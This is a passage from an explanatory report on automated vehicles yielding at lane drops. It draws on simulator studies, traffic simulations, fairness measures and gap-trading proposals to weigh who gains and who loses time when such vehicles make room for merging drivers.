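A 40 per cent reduction requires a to be about 0.83, which means five vehicles in the through lane for every one in the dropped lane. That ratio is plausible where most drivers merge early. In the Minnesota test, the queue shrank even though throughput fell slightly.

A trial of yielding should therefore count the vehicles that pass the lane drop and measure total travel time, including the time spent in the queue. It should also run on many days. A common rule of thumb for the number of days needed both with and without yielding is:

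days in each condition ≈ 16 × (day-to-day variation / expected gain)²

If the discharge rate typically varies by 5 per cent from day to day, a trial would need 16 days in each condition to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent gain, and 100 days in each to have the same chance of detecting a 2 per cent gain. The 5 per cent variation is illustrative, so a trial should first measure the actual variation at the chosen site.

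### What drivers do with small gaps

In two simulator studies, FHWA asked human drivers to merge from a ramp into lines of closely spaced automated vehicles that did not open gaps for them. The results therefore show what happens when automated vehicles do not yield, and give some clues about where a gap would have to be.

In FHWA's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2016), 48 drivers each merged four times into a lane moving at 113 km/h. Seventeen drove without automation and faced a repeating sequence of gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. Another 16 used automated speed control on the main road but adjusted their own speed to merge into gaps of 1.1 seconds. For the remaining 15, the car also controlled its speed during the merge.

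Drivers who controlled their own speed collided with another vehicle in 24 of 132 merges, or 18 per cent. More than half of these collisions happened on the first merge, so drivers improved quickly with practice. The group with automated merging had no collisions, but the simulator made them impossible unless the driver overrode the system or lost control.

The drivers without automation did not clearly prefer longer gaps. Of their 68 merges, 25 were into gaps of 1.0 second or less. FHWA concluded that they tended to take whichever gap was beside them at the end of the ramp instead of changing speed to reach a better one. So if a vehicle yields by opening a generous gap two cars further back, the merging driver may already have taken a smaller one.

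Several drivers who crashed had expected the vehicle behind to slow down. "In my mind, I think he should have let me in," one said. The researchers suggest that this expectation may have caused more of the collisions than a lack of driving skill did. If so, drivers may readily use a gap that opens beside them, but they may also move over before an automated vehicle makes room.

FHWA's *Comparing Merging Behaviors of Drivers with Vehicles Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025) tested 96 drivers. The experiment varied the size of the platoon and kept other traffic moderate, although the paper's full title refers to "various traffic densities". Each driver met platoons of one, three, five and seven automated vehicles, with 0.7-second gaps between vehicles. Half the drivers steered and controlled their speed themselves, and the other half had a car that could merge automatically. Half of each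 group also received a message that gave the platoon's size and advised them to merge behind it.

At the speed limit of 88.5 km/h, a gap of 0.7 seconds is about 17 metres. A 5-metre car centred in that gap would have 6 metres in front and 6 behind. Even so, about a third of merges with the larger platoons were into the middle of the platoon.

| Where drivers merged | Single vehicle | Platoons of three, five or seven |
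|---|---|---|
| Behind | 90.7% | 59.3% |
| In the middle | not possible | 32.3% |
| Ahead | 9.3% | 8.3% |

All 52 collisions involved the larger platoons and occurred in 18 per cent of merges with them. With seven vehicles instead of three, the odds of a collision were about 2.5 times as high, and the odds of merging into the middle of the platoon instead of behind it were 3.6 times as high. Drivers were supposed to imagine they were on their way to an important medical appointment, which may have made them less willing to wait.

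Drivers also took longer to merge with long platoons. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that a platoon of seven added 5.3 seconds to the merge compared with a single vehicle. If the platoon drives at the speed limit and each car is 5 metres long, six extra cars take about 5.4 seconds to pass. The added time is therefore roughly what a driver would lose by waiting for the whole platoon to pass. A gap in the middle of the platoon could let the driver merge without that wait.

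The messages cut the odds of a collision by about 70 per cent, and the odds of merging into the middle of a platoon instead of behind it by 77 per cent. But they also made drivers more likely to merge ahead of the larger platoons, although the advice was to slow down and merge behind. The estimated increase in those odds is nearly fifteenfold, but it is very imprecise, with a plausible range from about twofold to 102-fold. FHWA suggests that these drivers sped up to get in front.

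A yielding vehicle can't rely on a driver having understood a signal, either. Over the full drive, which included a separate experiment on lane closures, 80 drivers received at least one message, and 14 of them did not realise they had. Among the 48 who drove manually, 14 believed their car had the automated system. These answers concern messages inside the car, and drivers might notice a widening gap more easily because they already look for gaps.

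Neither study tested that. FHWA recommends that future experiments have the platoon make room in the middle. Those experiments should record how often drivers take the new gap, how long they hesitate and how fast they merge. Counting successful merges would not be enough, because in the earlier calculations whether yielding saves time depends largely on merging speed.

### Recognising that a lane is closed

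Roadworks often use electronic message signs, which human drivers can read but automated vehicles may have difficulty interpreting. ITS Joint Program Office's *Researchers Examined the Lane-Changing Behavior of Drivers* (2025) points out that an automated vehicle may therefore have less information about the road ahead than nearby human drivers. It summarises FHWA's *Lane-Change Response to Infrastructure Warning About Lane Closure* (2025), a driving-simulator study of closure warnings in a mix of automated and ordinary vehicles.

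Driverless cars have also mishandled closures on public roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided. These incidents don't show how the cars treat merging drivers, but a car that misjudges a closure is unlikely to yield in the right place.

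A vehicle that recognises the closure late must also slow much more sharply to yield. At 27 m/s (97 km/h), a vehicle that first detects the closure 150 metres away reaches it in less than 6 seconds. To fall back the 54 metres calculated earlier for a merge at 25 m/s, it would have to travel almost 10 m/s slower on average over that time. With 400 metres of warning, the average reduction would be less than 4 m/s. A road test of yielding should therefore record how far ahead the vehicle recognises each closure, as well as whether it lets the driver in.

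## Who pays for yielding, and how drivers respond to it

When an automated vehicle yields, it affects its own passengers, the human drivers behind it and the merging driver. Even if yielding reduces total delay, it makes someone later, often to save time for someone else. Drivers may also change their behaviour once they notice that automated vehicles give way, which can change who is delayed or cancel the time saved.

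### The cost of one yield

The table breaks down the losses in the earlier example, where a through lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour. The driver merges at 25 m/s if an automated vehicle yields, and otherwise enters behind it at 20 m/s or finds a natural gap.

| Who loses time | Vehicle yields | Vehicle holds speed, slow merge behind it | Vehicle holds speed, driver finds a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
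| Automated vehicle's passengers | 1.8 s | 0 | 0 |
| Human drivers behind it | 7.3 vehicle-seconds | 16 vehicle-seconds | 0 |
| Merging driver | 0 | 2 s | 0 |
| Total | 9.1 vehicle-seconds | 18 vehicle-seconds | 0 |

When yielding prevents a slow merge, it also saves time for the drivers behind the automated vehicle, so the nearest one loses 1.6 seconds instead of 2.4. Only the automated vehicle's passengers are worse off. When the merging driver would have found a gap anyway, the human drivers behind the automated vehicle bear four-fifths of the time wasted by yielding.

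The number of people in each vehicle also matters. An empty robotaxi loses no passenger time by yielding, but a bus with 40 people aboard loses 72 person-seconds. If each car carries one person, yielding saves everyone else far less, 10.7 person-seconds.

Small delays add up if the same vehicles always yield. Suppose each of two lanes carries 750 vehicles an hour, every fifth vehicle in the through lane is automated, and only automated vehicles make room. Each automated vehicle then has to let in five drivers. If those five merge together at 50 km/h, the automated vehicle loses 8.2 seconds, and the two human drivers behind it lose 5.2 and 2.2 seconds. Over 250 trips a year, someone who rides in the automated vehicle loses 34 minutes, while a human driver in the same lane loses about 8 on average.

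### A small saving that hides a large loss

Suppose 300 vehicles are waiting in each of two lanes, and one vehicle passes the lane drop every 2 seconds. If the lanes take turns, the average wait is about 10 minutes in each lane. Now suppose each through-lane vehicle lets in two drivers instead of one, and smoother merging raises the outflow by 1 per cent.

| Average wait | Taking turns | Two merging drivers for each through vehicle | Change |
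|---|---|---|---|
| Through lane | 10.0 min | 12.4 min | +2.4 min |
| Dropped lane | 10.0 min | 7.4 min | −2.6 min |
| All vehicles | 10.0 min | 9.9 min | −0.1 min |

Total waiting time falls from 100 vehicle-hours to 99, because drivers in the dropped lane wait about 13 vehicle-hours less and drivers in the through lane wait about 12 more. A trial that measured only total delay would show a small improvement but not the shift in delay from one lane to the other.

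A simulation for Georgia's transport department produced an even more lopsided result. Hunter, Guin and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Tools to Model Driver Behavior in a Cooperative and Driverless*, modelled a two-lane freeway on which every vehicle had to leave by a one-lane exit, much as two lanes narrow to one at a lane drop. The receiving lane, which led to the exit, carried 1,400 vehicles an hour. Flow in the merging lane rose in steps every 15 minutes, from zero to 2,000 vehicles an hour. The simulator set each vehicle to be either cooperative or uncooperative. Cooperative vehicles adjusted their speed to let others in and to fit into gaps when merging.

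| Cooperative vehicles | Exits from the receiving lane | Exits from the merging lane | Total in the last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 321 | 209 | 530 |
| All of the receiving lane only | 90 | 309 | 399 |
| All of the receiving lane, half of the merging lane | 77 | 365 | 442 |
| All vehicles | 123 | 410 | 533 |

When everyone cooperates, the total is almost the same as when nobody does, but the number that get out of the receiving lane is 62 per cent lower. When only the receiving lane cooperates, the total drops by a quarter. Hunter and colleagues attribute this partly to the longer headways that the merges left behind. Making room can therefore waste capacity if merging drivers do nothing to match the speed of the gap.

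One cooperative vehicle could also let in a whole queue. When a quarter of the vehicles in the merging lane were cooperative and none in the receiving lane were, 516 vehicles from the receiving lane and none from the merging lane got out in one 15-minute period. Half an hour later, the figures were 83 and 391. A cooperative vehicle would find a chance gap, enter the receiving lane and then let in the drivers still waiting beside it. A cap on the number of drivers each vehicle lets in is meant to prevent this.

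These counts come from one run per setting, with demand far above what one lane can carry. They are good evidence that a large transfer between lanes can occur while the total stays stable, but weak evidence of the transfer's exact size.

### Drivers who seek out automated vehicles

In other experiments, Hunter and colleagues gave some human drivers a strategy for exploiting automated vehicles. *Modeling Autonomous Vehicle-Targeted Aggressive Merging Behaviors in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Bae, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) describes the same model more briefly.

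The simulated road has two through lanes and an exit lane about 180 metres long. A queue from the traffic signal at the end of the exit ramp can back up into the exit lane. An aggressive driver stays in the faster lane beside this queue and looks for the furthest automated vehicle they can reach before the exit lane ends. They cut in as soon as their rear bumper clears the automated vehicle's front bumper, however small the gap. If they cannot reach an automated vehicle, they merge normally.

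Automated vehicles made up 10 to 50 per cent of traffic. About a third of all traffic took the exit, and of the exiting drivers in non-automated vehicles, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent were aggressive. At 1,200 vehicles an hour per lane, one setting had 84 automated vehicles, 378 aggressive drivers and 378 ordinary drivers leaving the freeway each hour.

The researchers ran each combination ten times. They then changed the signal timing so that the queue formed at the lower flow instead of the higher one.

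| Flow per lane | Queue in the exit lane? | Effect of aggressive drivers on travel times |
|---|---|---|
| 600 vehicles/h | No | Differences of a few seconds at most |
| 1,200 vehicles/h | Yes | Aggressive drivers gain, everyone else loses |
| 600 vehicles/h, less green time | Yes | Aggressive drivers gain, everyone else loses |
| 1,200 vehicles/h, more green time | No | No clear effect |

Average travel time for all exiting vehicles stayed roughly constant, so the time aggressive drivers saved was lost by others. Automated vehicles lost the most, but ordinary drivers also lost time, even though nobody targeted them, because some were behind automated vehicles that had to brake.

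In a separate test, ten aggressive drivers entered together. The vehicles behind them slowed by about 27 km/h when there was no queue and briefly stopped when there was one.

When more vehicles were automated, aggressive drivers had more of them to cut in front of. In the original runs with a queue, aggressive drivers' travel times rose as more drivers became aggressive if 10 or 20 per cent of vehicles were automated, but fell if 30 to 50 per cent were. In a milder version, drivers didn't cut in front of an automated vehicle if someone else had already done so, which did less harm to automated vehicles and ordinary drivers.

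The simulated automated vehicles braked only when a car began to cross into their lane, and did not open gaps for aggressive drivers beforehand. These drivers were exploiting collision avoidance, so switching off yielding would not have stopped them. At a lane drop, switching it off could even encourage the same behaviour, because drivers in the dropped lane would have no other way to merge.

Hunter and colleagues' model assumes that drivers will merge aggressively in front of automated vehicles. They cite companies' accounts of drivers tailgating their automated test vehicles and merging abruptly in front of them. They had planned to film real aggressive merges to refine the model, but restrictions on flying drones and other problems at the sites prevented it. The model also assumes that drivers can recognise an automated vehicle. Bae and colleagues suggest that designers consider whether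 a distinctive appearance is worth having. Drivers would find an unmarked vehicle harder to target, but those trying to merge would also find it harder to tell that the vehicle was likely to make room.

### When other drivers cancel the benefit

Drivers can undo the effect of altruistic vehicles without being aggressive. In the weaving-section model from Wang and colleagues, through vehicles in the outer lane either stay there or move to the inner lane. Selfish drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which nobody can save time by switching. If x is the share that stay, the delays are:

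delay if staying = K_s x + B_s

delay if moving over = K_b(1 − x) + B_b

Each K measures how quickly delay grows as more drivers make that choice, and each B is the delay that other traffic causes. At the equilibrium the two delays are equal, which gives:

x = (K_b + B_b − B_s) / (K_s + K_b)

In the cases the researchers analyse, too few selfish drivers stay in the outer lane. Suppose 60 out of 100 stay, but total delay would be lowest if 70 did. Automated vehicles then replace 30 of the 100 drivers, and a central controller directs them all to stay. This makes the outer lane less attractive to human drivers, so only 30 of the remaining 70 stay. The total is still 60, and total delay has not changed.

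Total delay starts to fall only when more than 60 of the 100 vehicles are automated. It reaches its minimum at 70 and stays there as the number rises further. These figures match the numerical example from Wang and colleagues, where the thresholds are about 0.6 and 0.7. Between the two thresholds, each automated vehicle's own cost rises sharply, and it starts to fall only after total delay has reached its minimum.

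The thresholds move when people differ in how much they care about others. In another example, with one type of human driver and one type of automated vehicle, delay fell as the share of automated vehicles rose from 0.65 to 0.70. With several types of each, it fell as the share rose from about 0.75 to 0.80. In general, delay stays constant while vehicles of one type are still split between the lanes, because they offset any change made by the others.

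*Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (Li, Brown and Horowitz, 2021) presents an earlier on-ramp model with the same structure in reverse. Too few selfish drivers move away from the ramp, so the altruistic vehicles move over. They reduce total delay only if their share exceeds the share of drivers who would have moved over anyway. Each altruistic vehicle chooses its lane without a central controller, weighing its own delay against the delay it adds for everyone according to an altruism level β between 0 (selfish) and 1 (minimising total delay).

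The published settings for one example give thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.60, so more than half of the through vehicles in that lane would have to be altruistic before anyone saved any time. The settings also imply that the best possible outcome reduces total delay by only about 1 per cent.

Partial altruism achieves most of that saving, however. If Φ is the share that would move over when everyone is selfish and Δ is the best share, then with enough altruistic vehicles the result is:

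share moving over = [(1 − β)Φ + 2βΔ] / (1 + β)

At β = 0.5, this covers two-thirds of the distance from Φ to Δ. The total delay curve flattens near its minimum, so going two-thirds of the way gives eight-ninths of the saving.

Altruistic vehicles may also misjudge how much delay they cause others. For settings like those in the example, Li and colleagues show that the altruism level with the smallest worst-case loss is 1/√(e_L e_U), where e_L and e_U are the smallest and largest factors by which the estimate may be wrong. If the estimate might be anywhere from one to four times the true delay, this level is 0.5.

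#### What carries over to a lane drop

The thresholds do not apply to a lane drop, because a vehicle in the through lane has no second lane to choose when two lanes become one. The models also describe traffic without a queue. At a lane drop, an automated vehicle can prevent a slow merge even if it is the only automated vehicle on the road.

Drivers do adapt in the same way at a lane drop, because they can choose a lane before they reach it. In the queue example above, the average wait is 5 minutes shorter in the dropped lane, so regular drivers would notice and start using it. If two merging drivers still entered for each through vehicle, the waits would become equal once 400 of the 600 vehicles used the dropped lane.

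That would remove the unfairness between lanes, but 400 drivers would have to merge instead of 300. If the extra merges left more voids and reduced the outflow by 1 per cent, the original saving would disappear. Drivers may take days or weeks to adapt, as they did to Minnesota's late-merge signs, so a trial should run long enough to observe the adaptation and should count the vehicles in each lane upstream.

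### Measuring courtesy and fairness

A yielding rule can include fairness directly, provided its designer has a way to measure it. Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics*, use the Gini coefficient, which economists normally apply to incomes. Applied to vehicle speeds, its usual form is:

G = Σ|v_i − v_j| / (2n²v̄)

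The sum covers every pair of the n recorded speeds, and v̄ is their average. G is 0 when all speeds are equal and rises as they spread out. The researchers calculated it for all vehicles over time, and also for the average speeds of vehicles that were yielding, changing lanes or doing neither. In the queue example, applying the formula to the two lanes' average waits gives 0 when the lanes take turns and 0.125 when two drivers enter for each through vehicle. The 1 per cent total saving does not show this transfer of waiting time between the lanes.

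The study compares the egoistic, altruistic and utilitarian rules described earlier with two others, local maximin and local utilitarianism. Under local maximin, a vehicle yields to a merging vehicle if this raises the lower of their two speeds. For example, it would slow from 15 to 7 m/s so that the merging vehicle could speed up from 3 to 8 m/s, because the lower speed would rise from 3 to 7. Under local utilitarianism, it would not yield in this case, because their combined speed would fall from 18 to 15.

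Under egalitarianism, a vehicle yields if doing so brings its speed and the merging vehicle's speed closer to the average for the whole road. Suppose yielding would slow it from 11 to 10 m/s and let the merging vehicle speed up from 5 to 10 m/s. It yields if the road's average is 15 m/s, but not if congestion has reduced the average to 6 m/s, because yielding would leave both vehicles well above average. In the simulations, the rule therefore discouraged yielding in congestion, just when yielding was needed. It worked well in light and moderate traffic but failed in heavy traffic, where it was also the least fair.

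Rules that kept traffic moving faster usually had fairer results too. Yielding could also help the vehicles that did it in heavy traffic, where their average speed rose as egoistic and altruistic vehicles became more willing to yield. In light traffic, their average speed fell.

The researchers measured how hard the following vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision when another merged in front. Under the egoistic and altruistic rules, the braking required was greatest when vehicles would yield only if the speed change was below about 4 per cent of their top speed, and this was less safe than not yielding at all. With limits of 10 per cent in moderate traffic and 20 per cent in heavy traffic, the braking required was below 0.5 m/s².

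Differences in courtesy between vehicles also caused problems. In one or two of every ten runs, traffic broke down and no vehicle yielded, which did not happen when every vehicle had the same average level of courtesy. Once vehicles waiting to merge had slowed to a crawl, even courteous vehicles did not yield because the disadvantage to them was too great. The researchers based the varied courtesy levels on a survey of 182 people about whether a car would, or should, sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. This question has little to do with merging, but the answers provided a realistic spread of attitudes.

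The Gini coefficient has weaknesses as a test of fairness. A road on which everyone crawls at the same speed gets a perfect score. The coefficient also does not depend on who loses time, so it would not show whether the same automated vehicles yielded every day. At a lane drop, average delay for each lane and type of vehicle would be more informative. The results apply to human merging drivers only by analogy.

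### Paying for a gap

Another remedy is to compensate the vehicle that gives up time. Lin, Li and Jabari (2019), in *Pay to change lanes*, propose that connected vehicles trade gaps. The two vehicles in a trade share their positions, speeds and values of time. Each estimates how many seconds it would gain from having the gap and converts them into money. The vehicle with the higher amount gets the gap and pays half of that amount to the other vehicle.

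In one example, a car changing lanes would gain 2.26 seconds, worth 0.62 cents at 10 dollars an hour. The car behind in the next lane would lose 0.34 seconds by making room, worth 0.23 cents at 25 dollars an hour. The first car pays the second 0.31 cents and changes lanes, which leaves both better off than if it had stayed in its lane.

The simulation used a two-lane road about 20 km long and assigned a value of time of 25 dollars an hour to a fifth of the vehicles and 10 dollars an hour to the rest. Each vehicle's benefit combined the monetary value of its time savings with its net payments.

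| Density | Benefit of trading gaps |
|---|---|
| Below 10 vehicles/km per lane | Close to zero, because drivers can change lanes freely |
| 10 to 120 vehicles/km per lane | Generally rises with density |
| Above 131 vehicles/km per lane | Close to zero, because almost nobody can move |

Payment therefore helps most in heavy traffic that can still move, including at densities like the 80 vehicles per kilometre in the standing queue described earlier. There, trading places can give the time saved to people who value it more. Average speeds improved only slightly. Vehicles with a high value of time paid to go faster, while the others earned money but went slower.

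The benefit was also close to zero when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles took part. A small group of high-paying vehicles saved up to about 38 per cent of their travel time, but a value of time above 40 dollars an hour brought no further gain because the vehicles ahead still blocked them.

The price does not always compensate the vehicle that yields. If the car behind stood to lose 0.50 cents instead of 0.23, it would still receive only 0.31 cents. The price is calculated as if the cars would collide without a deal, so the car's existing place in the lane has no value. For the same reason, a car that keeps its place has to pay the car it refuses to let in. Drivers could exploit this by requesting gaps they do not want.

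Drivers could also try to cheat the payment system. Lin and colleagues simulated vehicles that misreported their value of time and found that they benefited less than if they had been honest. The researchers suggest the system encourages honesty but leave a proof to later work. In their example, though, the first car could claim its time was worth 5 dollars an hour, still outbid the other and pay half as much. Jiang and colleagues point out that a vehicle could also slow down deliberately to create a gap and sell it. Charging it for the delay it caused would discourage this, but someone would have to measure that delay.

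That delay matters even when everyone is honest, because a payment between two vehicles compensates no one behind them. In the example at the start of this section, the followers bear four-fifths of the delay that a yield causes.

The proposal covers only optional lane changes. A driver near the end of a dropped lane cannot refuse a high price and stay in that lane, and most human drivers lack the equipment to pay. Credits, which Jiang and colleagues suggest, might suit automated vehicles better. A vehicle would earn a credit by yielding when the total gain was positive and spend it when it needed to merge. Human drivers without the equipment would still be let in for free.

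### Fairness when total delay stays the same

In a standing queue, one yield usually changes who waits but not the total delay, so yielding there needs a reason other than reducing total delay. One argument is that people should take turns. Many drivers already do so at merges, which is also the instruction on zipper signs. An automated vehicle that never lets anyone in benefits from other drivers' courtesy when it merges but does not return it.

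Taking turns justifies letting in one driver, but not every driver who wants to merge. In the Georgia simulation of a one-lane exit, 41 per cent of the traffic in the last 15 minutes arrived in the receiving lane. That lane supplied 61 per cent of the vehicles that got out when nobody cooperated and 23 per cent when everyone did, so the split was about equally far from proportional in both cases.

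Yielding may also be worthwhile because it prevents forced merges. Even if an automated vehicle can brake in time when someone cuts in, the human driver behind it may not, and Bae and colleagues warn of rear-end collisions in this situation. Yielding is safer only if the automated vehicle slows gently and early, because braking hard to let someone in creates the same risk.

Critics can object that yielding rewards queue-jumping. If drivers know someone will always let them in at the end of the dropped lane, people who merged early lose their places to those who did not. This objection is weak where signs direct drivers to use both lanes, because drivers who stay in the dropped lane are following instructions. It is stronger where signs direct drivers to merge early, and at exits like the one in Georgia, where aggressive drivers could have joined the queue at the back. Letting in only one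 driver per automated vehicle reduces the reward for queue-jumping without leaving anyone stranded.

Passengers may also object that they never agreed to give their time to strangers. Yielding once usually delays them by a few seconds, and taxi passengers already accept it when their drivers let others in. But some journeys are urgent. Jiang and colleagues mention a man whose Tesla drove him to hospital while he had a blood clot in his lungs. A passenger in that position should be able to switch yielding off.

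Letting every passenger choose a level of courtesy is riskier, given the breakdowns in the simulations with varied levels. A common default with an emergency override would allow for urgent needs and keep the vehicles' behaviour consistent. The human drivers behind would still have no say, although they can lose more time in total than the passengers do. Limiting how much one yield may delay these drivers would protect them, whatever the passengers choose.
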